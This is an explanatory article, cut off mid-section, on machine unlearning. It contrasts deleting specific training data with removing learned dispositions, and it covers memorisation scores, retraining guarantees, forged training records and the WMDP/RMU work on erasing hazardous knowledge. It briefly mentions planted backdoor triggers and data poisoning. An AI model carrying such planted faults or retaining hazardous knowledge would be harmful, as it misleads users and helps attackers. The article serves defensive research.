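# Erasing the Influence of Training Data and Erasing a Learned Disposition

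## What training examples leave in a model

Machine unlearning is research on making a trained model forget something without retraining it from scratch. It has two aims. Data deletion removes the influence of specific training examples, such as the records of a person who wants a company to erase them. Disposition removal takes away a general ability or habit that many examples jointly support, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, or a habit of flattering the user. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the early work on data deletion to European privacy law, whose "right to be forgotten" lets people ask for their data to be erased. Interest in removing dispositions grew later, as developers trained very large models on text that included toxic and dangerous material.

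Researchers disagree about whether "unlearning" should mean erasing the influence of training data or erasing a learned disposition, and about how far either is possible in a trained model. Their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a training example changes a model.

### Training and learning

A language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model makes few errors on a finite dataset. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "learning" for achieving few errors on the whole distribution from which the dataset came, including cases that were not in the dataset. Training often produces learning, but not always. A model has overfitted when its errors keep falling on the training data but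 rise on fresh data.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and questions from standard tests inserted, each a known number of times between 0 and 256. On several tests, inserting a question once was enough to raise accuracy on that question. On questions from the same tests that were not in the corpus, the models trained with insertions mostly did no better than their counterparts, and on WinoGrande, a reasoning test, they did worse. They had learned specific answers but not the general skill, and Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test items is too little to learn a task from.

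Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the information a model holds about a specific dataset from the information it holds about the process that produced the data. A model that correctly gives the value of 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer or worked it out, and the output alone does not show which. To measure pure storage, they trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised individual samples until that capacity was full. With still more data, they memorised individual samples less and learned reusable patterns instead.

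Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of the size of that text. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters. Such a model can keep only a small fraction of its corpus as separate facts about separate documents.

Language models are also trained in phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous general corpus. In fine-tuning, its developer continues the training on much smaller, chosen datasets, for instance to make it follow instructions or keep to a certain manner. Developers now look to this later phase, also called post-training, for a growing share of their capability gains, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific report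 of that name. Liu considers forgetting far more tractable for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data, partly because a developer can fine-tune a large model under formal privacy guarantees but can hardly pretrain one that way.

### Capability, tendency and suppression

In this field, "disposition" covers both capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and tendencies, meaning what it does by default or in a given context. Nearly any current language model has the capability to write a flattering letter on request, but one that praises every business plan it receives also has a tendency to flatter. A developer may want to remove that tendency and keep the capability, or may want to remove the capability itself, as with weapons knowledge.

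In either case, the behaviour can stop while its basis stays in the weights, which is called suppression. Liu describes the simplest form, a prompt that tells the model to pretend not to know who Harry Potter is. This leaves the weights unchanged, and it works best for subjects the model knows well, because the model needs the knowledge to avoid showing it.

### Measuring what one example contributes

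The influence of an example is the difference that including it in training makes to the model. In principle, this is simple to measure by training one model with the example and another without it, then comparing the two. Because the starting weights and the order of the data vary by chance, the comparison has to be between averages over many runs.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a memorisation score for classifiers, which are models that assign labels to inputs:

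mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f from A(D)] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f from A(D∖i)]

Here D is the training dataset and A is the training algorithm. Example i in D has input xᵢ (say, a picture) and label yᵢ (say, "chair"). A(D) means running the algorithm on the whole dataset, f is a model that training produces, and D∖i is the dataset without example i. Pr is a probability over the randomness in training. The score is the probability that a model trained on example i gives it its label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5.

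Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat picture labeled "chair". A model can predict that label only if it trains on that picture, so the score is high. An ordinary cat picture labeled "cat" scores near zero, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cats in the dataset.

Feldman asked why good models memorise at all. He argues that natural data has a long tail of rare cases, and a learner that meets one strange example cannot tell whether it is an error or the only visible member of a small but real group. The learner does better on average by fitting all such examples. In a simulated dataset of 50,000 samples with a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples appear exactly once, and a learner that fits these poorly falls about 7% short of the best achievable accuracy.

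An example can also change what a model does elsewhere. Triantafillou and colleagues take the formula for this from Kulynych and colleagues, who call it cross-influence:

xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f from A(D)] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f from A(D∖i)]

The only new symbol is j, a different example from i. The formula still compares models trained with and without example i, but it scores them on example j. Together, the two quantities predict how retraining without an example affects the model. If both are low, nothing changes. If the memorisation score is high and cross-influence is low, the model does worse on the removed example but not on others. If both are high, it does worse on other examples too.

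Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that applying these definitions directly to score each of 50,000 examples with reasonable precision would take millions of training runs. Instead, they trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given example with those that weren't. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. They also found 1,462 test pictures on which some memorised training picture had a marked effect. For 1,298 of these, the effect came from a single training picture, so some of what a model can do depends on one example.

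Language models have no labels in this sense, so *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) adapts the idea by replacing the probability of a correct label with a measure of how well a model performs on a document. It averages this measure separately over models that trained on the document and models that did not.

### The phone number and the flattery

The following case is invented, and simpler than any real one. A corpus holds one document with a private phone number and 1,000 documents that teach flattery. Any 50 of the 1,000 are enough to teach it, and 49 are not. A model that trains on the whole corpus recites the number when someone asks for it and flatters everyone it talks to. The developer then deletes documents and retrains from scratch:

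| Documents deleted | Recites the number? | Flatters? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The phone document | No | Yes |
| Any 1 flattery document | Yes | Yes |
| Any 20 flattery documents | Yes | Yes |
| Any 950 flattery documents | Yes | Yes |
| All 1,000 flattery documents | Yes | No |

The phone document has the highest possible memorisation score, 1 − 0 = 1, and no cross-influence on anything else. Let F(k) be the share of flattering answers from a model trained on k of the flattery documents. F(k) is 1 when k is at least 50 and 0 below that. The influence of one document is F(1,000) − F(999) = 1 − 1 = 0. The influence of any twenty is F(1,000) − F(980), also 0. The influence of all 1,000 is F(1,000) − F(0) = 1, even though each document's individual influence is 0.

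No other way of assigning individual scores fixes this. Deleting any 500 of the documents has no effect, so the scores of any 500 would have to sum to zero. The scores of all 1,000 would then also sum to zero, but the true effect of deleting them all is 1. Feldman and Zhang's random subsets do not help either, because a random 70% of the corpus nearly always contains around 700 flattery documents, enough to produce the full effect. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, would give each document one thousandth. That gets the total right but wrongly predicts that deleting half the documents halves the flattery.

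In a real model, the threshold would be a slope, and individual examples would have tiny influences instead of exactly zero. Whether a lone phone number is memorized also depends on how much other data the model is trained on and when the number appears in training. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the same text, inserted the same number of times, left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) than in one trained on 100 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of its training no longer retained them by the end.

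### Why individual influences do not add up

The cause in the invented case is redundancy, since each flattery document has 999 others that can take its place. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect in a small language model. They fine-tuned it 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique, and the other 500 were 100 sets of five near-identical versions. Records with near-duplicates had about a third as much influence on themselves as unique records did (0.495 against 1.410). Yet the models' answers for the records with near-duplicates scored about five times higher on a standard measure of similarity to the original text, so the influence score was lowest for the text the models had absorbed most firmly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying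 Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes the same problem for images, where two very similar pictures unlike anything else in the dataset will not score high even if the model has memorised both.

In practice people often add individual influences anyway, because retraining without each group of interest takes too much computation. The usual tool, the influence function, uses a model's gradients to estimate the effect of slightly changing an example's weight. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that influences add up this way because of the approximation, not because actual retraining works that way. The sum underestimates the effect of removing similar examples. It also overestimates the effect of adding near-duplicates, because it counts their shared effect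 repeatedly. Their estimator includes a term for each pair of examples, and it tracked real retraining better than the plain sum in six tests on small models.

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simfluence* that a hundred examples that teach something common and essential can each rank below, in influence, a single example that teaches something minor but unique. They add that the opposite also happens, when a model learns something only from several examples in combination. The invented corpus shows this if its flattery documents are reduced to exactly 50. Removing any one of them then ends the flattery, so each has an influence of 1 and the influences sum to 50, although the group's true effect is still 1.

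*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites earlier evidence that sums of influences can put groups in nearly the right order while greatly misestimating the size of the effect. The sums may be good enough for choosing which data to inspect first, but they are poor grounds for concluding that a deletion will end a behaviour.

Something like the invented contrast appears in real pretraining data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones. For the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. Documents that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help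 with the others, and individual documents mattered less for mathematics than for facts. These figures are estimates from influence functions. The 5 million documents are also a sample, so a few decisive mathematical documents could lie outside it, but Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because worked answers did occur in the sample and had little influence.

### One word for two aims

Cao and Yang coined "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that can forget particular data and whatever derives from them, according to Triantafillou and colleagues. Later researchers applied the word, and often the methods, to removing dangerous knowledge, artistic styles and hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now covers both uses. Its entry for *machine unlearning* describes a technique for "selectively removing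 the influences of specific training data points" and lists two purposes: removing "unwanted capabilities or knowledge", and letting users request the removal of their records. The wording comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, which is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

So the entry gives the same operation for both purposes. It works for the owner of the phone number. But a developer who wants to end the flattery and can name only 20 of the documents behind it could carry out the operation perfectly and still have a model that flatters as much as before.

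## The view that unlearning means deleting a named set of data

On one view, that developer has asked for the wrong operation. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that researchers on large language models (LLMs) should use "machine unlearning" only for data deletion. Someone has to name a forget set, the exact examples whose influence should be removed. The result then has to match the retraining reference, the model that training from scratch on all the other data would have produced.

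Their main argument is that these two requirements settle what counts as success, while a request to forget a topic or a behaviour does not. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Forgetting Stephen King might cover his life, his novels, or other people's discussion of the film versions. A ban on help with bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions or extend to a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Sensible people will draw these lines differently. A forget set removes that choice, because whether a model retrained without certain documents would mention the Eiffel Tower is a question of fact, even if nobody ever trains that model.

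Yoon and colleagues sort most other work on LLM unlearning by what the developer is trying to do:

| What the developer does | Their name for it |
| --- | --- |
| Makes chosen outputs less probable | Suppression |
| Distorts the model's internal activity on chosen inputs, so that its answers become unreliable | Obfuscation |
| Overwrites a fact with a replacement | Editing |
| Trains the model to decline or to answer "I don't know" | Refusal, a form of alignment |
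| Filters inputs or outputs and leaves the weights alone | Inference-time intervention |

They admit that the categories overlap, and they consider the work valuable. They object that a paper can claim deletion in its introduction and then test only whether the model does not output the information.

### The legal origin

The retraining standard is as old as the term "unlearning". In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang measured the "completeness" of unlearning as the share of test inputs on which the altered system and a retrained one give the same prediction, correct or not. One of their motives was legal. By October 2014, Google had removed 171,183 links under a "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court, but removing a record does not change the models that learned from it.

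Cao and Yang's method works for models that are computed only from a few running totals over the training data. To delete an example, the operator subtracts its contribution from each total and recomputes the model. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. Neural networks have no such totals, because each training update depends on all the updates before it.

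*Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) describes the legal right to be forgotten, which is in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The California Consumer Privacy Act contains a similar right. Lawmakers wrote these rights with databases in mind, where deletion means removing a record.

Regulators have sometimes gone further and made companies delete whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. The FTC had alleged that the company misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction", according to the Harvard JOLT Digest. Deleting a model removes the influence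 of the data, but it also destroys whatever the company had built from data it was entitled to use, which data deletion tries to preserve.

### What "indistinguishable from retraining" means

Because training involves chance, the definition compares two distributions, the models that the deletion procedure might produce and the models that retraining might produce. In the strictest version, the two must be identical. The usual relaxation comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a computation can reveal about any one record. It requires that, for every set O of possible models,

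Pr[U ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ O] + δ

Pr[R ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ O] + δ

U is the model after deletion, R is a model retrained without the forget set, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training and in the deletion procedure. O can be any group of models, such as all those that recite a certain phone number. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. Deletion is exact when both are zero. If 20% of retrained models have some property, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between about 18% and 22% of the models after deletion must have it too. Raising ε to 1 gives a much weaker guarantee, with a range of roughly 7% to 54%.

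If the developer deletes the phone document from the previous section's invented corpus, no retrained model recites the number. Under the first line of the definition, a model may then recite it after deletion with probability at most δ. If the developer instead deletes 20 flattery documents, every retrained model still flatters. Retraining then has zero probability of producing a model that does not flatter. Deletion may produce one with probability at most δ, so a procedure that removed the flattery would violate the definition.

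Yoon and colleagues also accept measures of distance other than this formula, including those based only on outputs, provided the comparison is with retraining.

### Meeting the standard without full retraining

One way to meet the standard exactly is to arrange training so that little of it has to be repeated. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) describe a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Each example therefore affects only one model. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves the model before adding each new slice. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last state saved before the example was added.

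With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and top-five accuracy (how often the right label was among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting each model from one already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the drop to the small amount of data each model trains on. Feldman's long tail suggests a further reason: if a rare case appears in only one shard, the other 19 models can outvote the one that learned it. Sharding also no longer saves time by reducing the amount of retraining once the number of requests reaches about three times the number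 of shards.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adjust the finished weights instead. Their method applies to linear models whose training loss has a single lowest point, so that the target of retraining is unique. At that point, the pulls that the training examples exert on the weights cancel out. Taking away one example leaves an imbalance equal to its own pull, and a single step of Newton's method estimates where the remaining pulls would balance:

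w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* denotes the trained weights and w⁻ the weights after removal. Δ is the removed example's contribution to the gradient, including its share of a penalty on large weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The correction H⁻¹Δ is the removed example's influence function, used here as a deletion method.

If the loss is exactly quadratic, as in least-squares regression, the step produces exactly the retrained model. Otherwise it leaves a small error, and the direction of that error could reveal something about the deleted example even if the weights are close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight is zero unless a certain example was in the data, so any nonzero value left in that weight reveals that the example was there. To hide the error, they add a large enough random term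 to the loss during the original training. They keep a running bound on the accumulated error and retrain when it exceeds what the noise can hide.

Removing an example from a classifier of handwritten digits took 0.04 seconds, while retraining took 15.6 seconds. In a task of recognising scenes in photographs, accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining became necessary. Oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections and typical ones the smallest, as one would expect from memorisation scores. The guarantee does not extend to ordinary deep networks, whose losses have many low points. Guo and colleagues could apply it to a deep network only by confining the removal to a linear top layer and training the layers below on public data or under differential privacy.

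The common approach for deep networks is to train the model further so that its error rises on the forget set and stays steady elsewhere. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) identifies a basic flaw in this approach, called the missing targets problem. The error on a deleted example should rise only to the level it would have in a model retrained without the forget set. Nobody knows that level, and it differs between examples. For some, the error may hardly rise because similar examples remain in the training data. These methods therefore raise the error too much on some examples and not enough on others.

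Their own method, datamodel matching, predicts the targets. A datamodel is a simple formula that estimates a model's output on an input x from the list of examples in its training set. To fit one, they train many models on random subsets of the data and work out by regression how much each example i adds to the output on x. Calling that amount βᵢ(x), the prediction for the retrained model is

predicted output on x = current output on x − the sum of βᵢ(x) over the forget set

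They then fine-tune the original model until its outputs match these predictions on the forget set and on a small sample of the retain set, the data whose effects should stay. In tests on two sets of small photographs, the fine-tuned model came close to a fully retrained one. When the targets were the outputs of actual retrained models, fine-tuning needed less than 5% of the computation of retraining, and predicted targets worked nearly as well.

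That figure leaves out the compute needed to estimate the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time requirement spread over many requests. When they studied this requirement, they used between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs, which would be infeasible for a large language model. An estimator that needed less compute worked less well. They also have not proved that the method satisfies the (ε, δ) definition. Their evidence is that they compared the outputs of 100 models after deletion with those of 100 retrained models.

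The prediction also adds up individual effects, so it fails when documents are redundant. In the flattery corpus, every βᵢ for flattery would be zero, so using the prediction to unlearn all 1,000 documents would leave the flattery in place. Georgiev and colleagues tested small forget sets, where this problem is less likely to arise.

### Skills that come from the deleted data

Yoon and colleagues argue that a definition of unlearning based on particular documents covers more than what a model can recite. They say it also covers "derived capabilities", which are skills or habits that a model learns from the forget set and applies well beyond it.

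In Yoon and colleagues' main case, a company trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote. Several AI providers forbid this use of their outputs. The model improves at mathematics, and the company later has to delete the solutions. It could train the model to refuse the questions in that dataset, and a test made of those questions would show complete success. But the model would keep its improvement on other mathematics problems. Yoon and colleagues conclude in their conference slides, "The derived capability survives suppression — so it is not unlearned."

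The retraining reference determines how much of the skill must go. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model solves 60% of a set of new problems and a model retrained without the solutions would solve 40%. Deletion should bring the score down to about 40%. If the retrained model would also solve 60%, because it learned the same methods from textbooks, the skill may stay, and removing it would delete too much. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *AI model disgorgement* about a model that tells cats from dogs. After forgetting one photograph of a dog, it should label that photograph as a model never trained on it would, rather than start calling the dog a cat.

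A deletion request can therefore remove an ability that developers value, which they may not like. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that a method designed to keep a skill that came from the forget set may be useful but does not perform machine unlearning. This is the most persuasive part of their case, because the owner of the solutions objects to the advantage the other company gained from them, and the company keeps that advantage if its model only refuses to repeat them. On this view, data deletion can also remove a disposition, provided the forget set contains everything that supports it. Yoon and colleagues therefore want tests on new problems that require the same skill. In cases of data poisoning, where an attacker plants examples to induce a fault, they want tests for that fault.

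### What four benchmarks measure

Yoon and colleagues checked four widely used benchmarks against their definition:

| Benchmark | Compares with a retrained model? | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU | Yes | The probabilities the model gives to right and wrong answers are distributed as in the retrained model |
| MUSE | For one of the three criteria they describe | Privacy leakage close to the retrained model's; for memorised text and facts, as little overlap with the original as possible |
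| RWKU | No | The model fails to produce facts about the real world under many kinds of questioning, some of it adversarial |
| WMDP | No | Lower accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |

Only TOFU's main score tests for data deletion throughout, and several later papers that use TOFU leave out the retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. The problem with MUSE is that it treats less overlap with the reference text as better. A retrained model will often overlap somewhat, because it can get an answer partly right from general knowledge. A model that refuses every question has almost no overlap, so it scores better than a model that answers as the retrained model would.

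Yoon and colleagues based their audit on a reading of scoring rules and ran no new experiments. Its verdicts on RWKU and WMDP are less damaging than they may sound. WMDP is meant to measure whether a model has lost a dangerous capability, and its score can be good evidence of that, but it is not evidence that the influence of particular documents has gone.

### Whether anyone can check

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that comparing models cannot establish deletion. Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, and each update is an average over the batch, so two different batches can produce almost the same update. A company could therefore edit the record of its training run, replacing every batch that contains the example to be deleted with another that has nearly the same effect. The altered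 record would show a plausible training run that never used the example and ended at exactly the weights the company already has. The company could then leave the model unchanged and still claim to have deleted the example.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They proved that forging is possible in principle if batches can be made large enough, and they tested it on a small network for handwritten digits. They sampled individual training steps that had used a given example and looked for substitute batches without it. With batches of 1,000 examples, the substitutes reproduced the updates to within about 0.000001, in the units of the network's weights. The experiment covered only single steps of one small network, so it does not show how easily anyone could forge the full training record of a large one. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the training record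 can prove deletion, and that an auditor can only check which procedure the company ran.

Forging undermines the definition less than Thudi and colleagues suggest. Bourtoule and colleagues had already noted that models trained on different datasets may happen to have the same weights, but the definition compares distributions of models, so one such match does not satisfy it. If a company does nothing about the phone document, it keeps producing models that recite the number, while retraining never produces one. Under the definition, the company has not unlearned the document, however good its forged record is. Thudi and colleagues reply that a forger could also choose batches so that the distributions match. But that uses knowledge of the deleted data to change the training procedure, which the definition holds fixed.

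They are right about verification, however. An outsider sees one model and one record, not a distribution. Yoon and colleagues concede in their slides that nobody can check indistinguishability directly, but they argue that difficulty of measurement doesn't justify using the term loosely. That defends the term but gives a regulator nothing to inspect. Thudi and colleagues propose verifiable computation, which would prove which data went into each step of training. They add that this would not be enough either, because a company could still run a genuine computation on forged batches unless someone also controls where the data comes from.

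### Cost, and whether the target is the right one

Nobody will retrain a frontier model to answer a deletion request, and researchers often cannot retrain one even to test a method that needs less compute. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be well defined even if it is unattainable, and that researchers who cannot retrain should say what they compare with instead. They suggest repeating only the stage of training that used the forget set, running the comparison on a smaller model, or using a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the forget set.

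Some of these substitutes are better than others. If the forget set appeared only in fine-tuning, a developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning without it, which produces the true retraining reference with modest compute. For pretraining data, the developer may have only the small model for comparison, and a small model may never acquire the relevant skill, with or without the documents. The standard is therefore hardest to apply to the broad abilities that pretraining produces.

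Another objection is that the retrained model may not be what people want. If two documents contain the same phone number and only one is listed for deletion, a model that has perfectly unlearned that document will still recite the number. Yoon and colleagues consider this correct because the model is using data that nobody asked to remove, and they treat any stricter demand as a matter of policy. The number's owner is unlikely to be satisfied. Hutson and colleagues argue that privacy law is meant to give people control over their information, and that a model can undermine that control even when it behaves just like a retrained one. Privacy law thus only partly supports the retraining standard it gave rise to.

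Yoon and colleagues would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as separate terms, as a compromise, if each had its own guarantee and tests. This would accommodate a developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of biological weapons but cannot list the documents it learned from. However, the definition still gives that developer no target, because without a forget set there is no retrained model to match.

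## The view that the target is the behaviour the examples share

Triantafillou and colleagues call data deletion "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for disposition removal, in which a developer supplies some examples of a behaviour (the forget set) and the target is the whole behaviour. The names follow their distinction between training, which is done on a dataset, and learning, which extends beyond it. Untraining undoes the training on part of the dataset, while unlearning should extend beyond the forget set.

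### A reference model for a behaviour

Their definition, which they present as a sketch, keeps the idea of comparing with a retrained model but changes which model that is. Let B be the behaviour, and let S_full be every example in the training dataset D that shows it. The forget set S contains only some representative examples of B. An unlearning procedure U succeeds if

U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full)

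On this view, the model that the procedure produces from the trained model A(D), the forget set and the dataset should be indistinguishable from a model that never trained on any example of the behaviour. For data deletion, the comparison is with A(D∖S) instead. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how to measure indistinguishability, and the (ε, δ) formula would work.

Suppose the developer in the invented case hands over the 20 flattery documents they can identify. S_full is the set of all 1,000 flattery documents, including the 980 they cannot identify.

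| Aim | Model to match | Recites the number? | Flatters? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data deletion | Retrained without the 20 documents | Yes | Yes |
| Disposition removal | Retrained without all 1,000 | Yes | No |

The definition also requires a procedure to leave the rest of the model intact. A procedure that ended the flattery by wrecking the model would not meet the definition, because the retrained model still recites the phone number.

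A few examples do not determine which behaviour to remove, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the 20 documents all praise business plans, as do 300 of the 1,000. If the developer means "praising business plans", S_full contains those 300 documents. A model retrained on the other 700 still flatters everyone, including business owners, because any 50 documents are enough to teach flattery. If the developer means flattery in general, the retrained model flatters nobody. The same forget set therefore leads to opposite results, so the developer has to describe the behaviour as well as supply examples of it.

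### Where the two aims part

The two aims coincide when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues mention one other possibility, a forget set without which a model would learn nothing from the remaining examples, but they do not expect it in practice. The version of the invented corpus with exactly 50 flattery documents comes close to this, because removing any one of them ends the flattery.

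Erasing the influence of training examples and erasing the disposition they share can have completely different results. If the model has not memorised the examples in the forget set, the right way to delete their influence is to leave the model as it is, because a model retrained without them would be almost the same. Using the same forget set to remove the disposition would require a large change to the model.

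Training under differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the probability of any outcome, so a request to delete one record requires no action. The guarantee is weaker for groups of records. If the limit for one record is ε, the standard limit for k records is kε. With ε = 0.1, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.11, and 20 records by a factor of at most 7.4. For 1,000 records the factor is e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number, which is effectively no limit. A model can therefore learn to flatter from 1,000 documents even when a strict privacy guarantee covers each of them.

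### Why membership tests suit only one aim

A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to predict whether a given example was in its training data. Researchers often use it to evaluate data deletion. If the attack can still identify the deleted examples, some of their influence remains.

For disposition removal, a good result on this test means little. If the model never memorised the 20 flattery documents, the attack may fail to detect them even before the developer changes anything, and the model flatters both before and after the change. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the attack might still succeed on other examples of the behaviour, which would show that the model had kept it. A more direct test is to give the model new prompts that invite flattery.

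The aim also affects how to read other results. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which two common methods stopped a model from producing a target text, but the model still produced paraphrases of it. That is a failure if the developer wants the knowledge gone, but it may be correct if the developer wants to delete a single document, since a model retrained without that document might produce the same paraphrases.

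### Related definitions

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2026), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, also aim at a whole domain, such as toxic language, but their definition is about the data. They treat the unwanted domain as a probability distribution p₁ and the wanted one as p₂, and look for an edited dataset with a distribution p such that

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ a and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ b

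KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution predicts data from the first and is zero when they are the same. The edited data should predict the unwanted domain badly (a is large) and the wanted domain well (b is small).

For bell curves of equal width, Allouah and colleagues showed that the smallest possible b for a given a is (√a − √KL(p₁‖p₂))² when a is at least KL(p₁‖p₂). If both curves have width 1, with the unwanted one centred on 0 and the wanted one on 2, the divergence between them is half the squared distance between their centres, which is 2. Keeping only the wanted data gives a = 2 and b = 0. Raising a further distorts the data that should stay. To reach a = 4.5, for example, the edited data would have to centre on 3, which raises b to 0.5. Triantafillou and colleagues' reference corresponds to b = 0, since their retrained model learns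 from the wanted data alone.

Allouah and colleagues had the full list of unwanted examples and tested how few they could delete. They trained a classifier to flag toxic comments, then removed comments containing any of five common profanities from the training data and retrained it. The classifier still caught about 88% of profane comments until they had removed about four-fifths of those in the training data. At that point, removing the most typical profane comments first lowered the share caught by nearly 20 points, while random removal had to reach 95% for a similar effect. In a test with images, deleting a well-chosen half of the cat pictures halved accuracy on cats. These were small models, but the lack of change until most examples were gone resembles the invented flattery corpus, where deleting 950 documents changes nothing. The method doesn't help a developer who can identify only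 20 of the unwanted documents.

In *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, Pandey and Kulkarni (2026) restate the criterion as a hypothesis test that compares the edited data with each of the two domains. They also prove rules for combining several unwanted domains.

Model editing also requires a change to extend beyond the examples. An editor who changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome also wants the model to answer "Rome" when someone phrases the question differently. But editing replaces the old fact with a new one, and researchers judge it by the model's answers rather than by comparing its weights with those of a retrained model.

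Concept erasure removes a concept, such as gender, from a model's internal activity or prevents the model from generating it. Some methods guarantee that no linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the model's internal signals, can detect the concept afterwards. A more complex classifier may still detect it, and the model may still differ from one that never learned the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues cite evidence that erasing one concept can damage others entangled with it.

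### Removing hazardous knowledge with WMDP and RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) pursued the aim behind this definition two years before it appeared. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, they described their goal as "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". The published benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security.

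The questions are a proxy because publishing the most dangerous ones would help attackers. Li and colleagues asked experts for questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of dangerous knowledge. The questions test expert virology, for example, but not recipes for weapons or the basic biology that a model should keep. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

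To remove the knowledge, Li and colleagues introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. RMU trains the model further to reduce a loss computed from the activations at one layer:

forget loss = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in hazardous text

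retain loss = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over tokens t in harmless text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

M_updated(t) is the list of activations for token t in the model being trained, and M_frozen(t) is the same list in a copy that is not trained. The double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and the number c sets how far along u the target lies.

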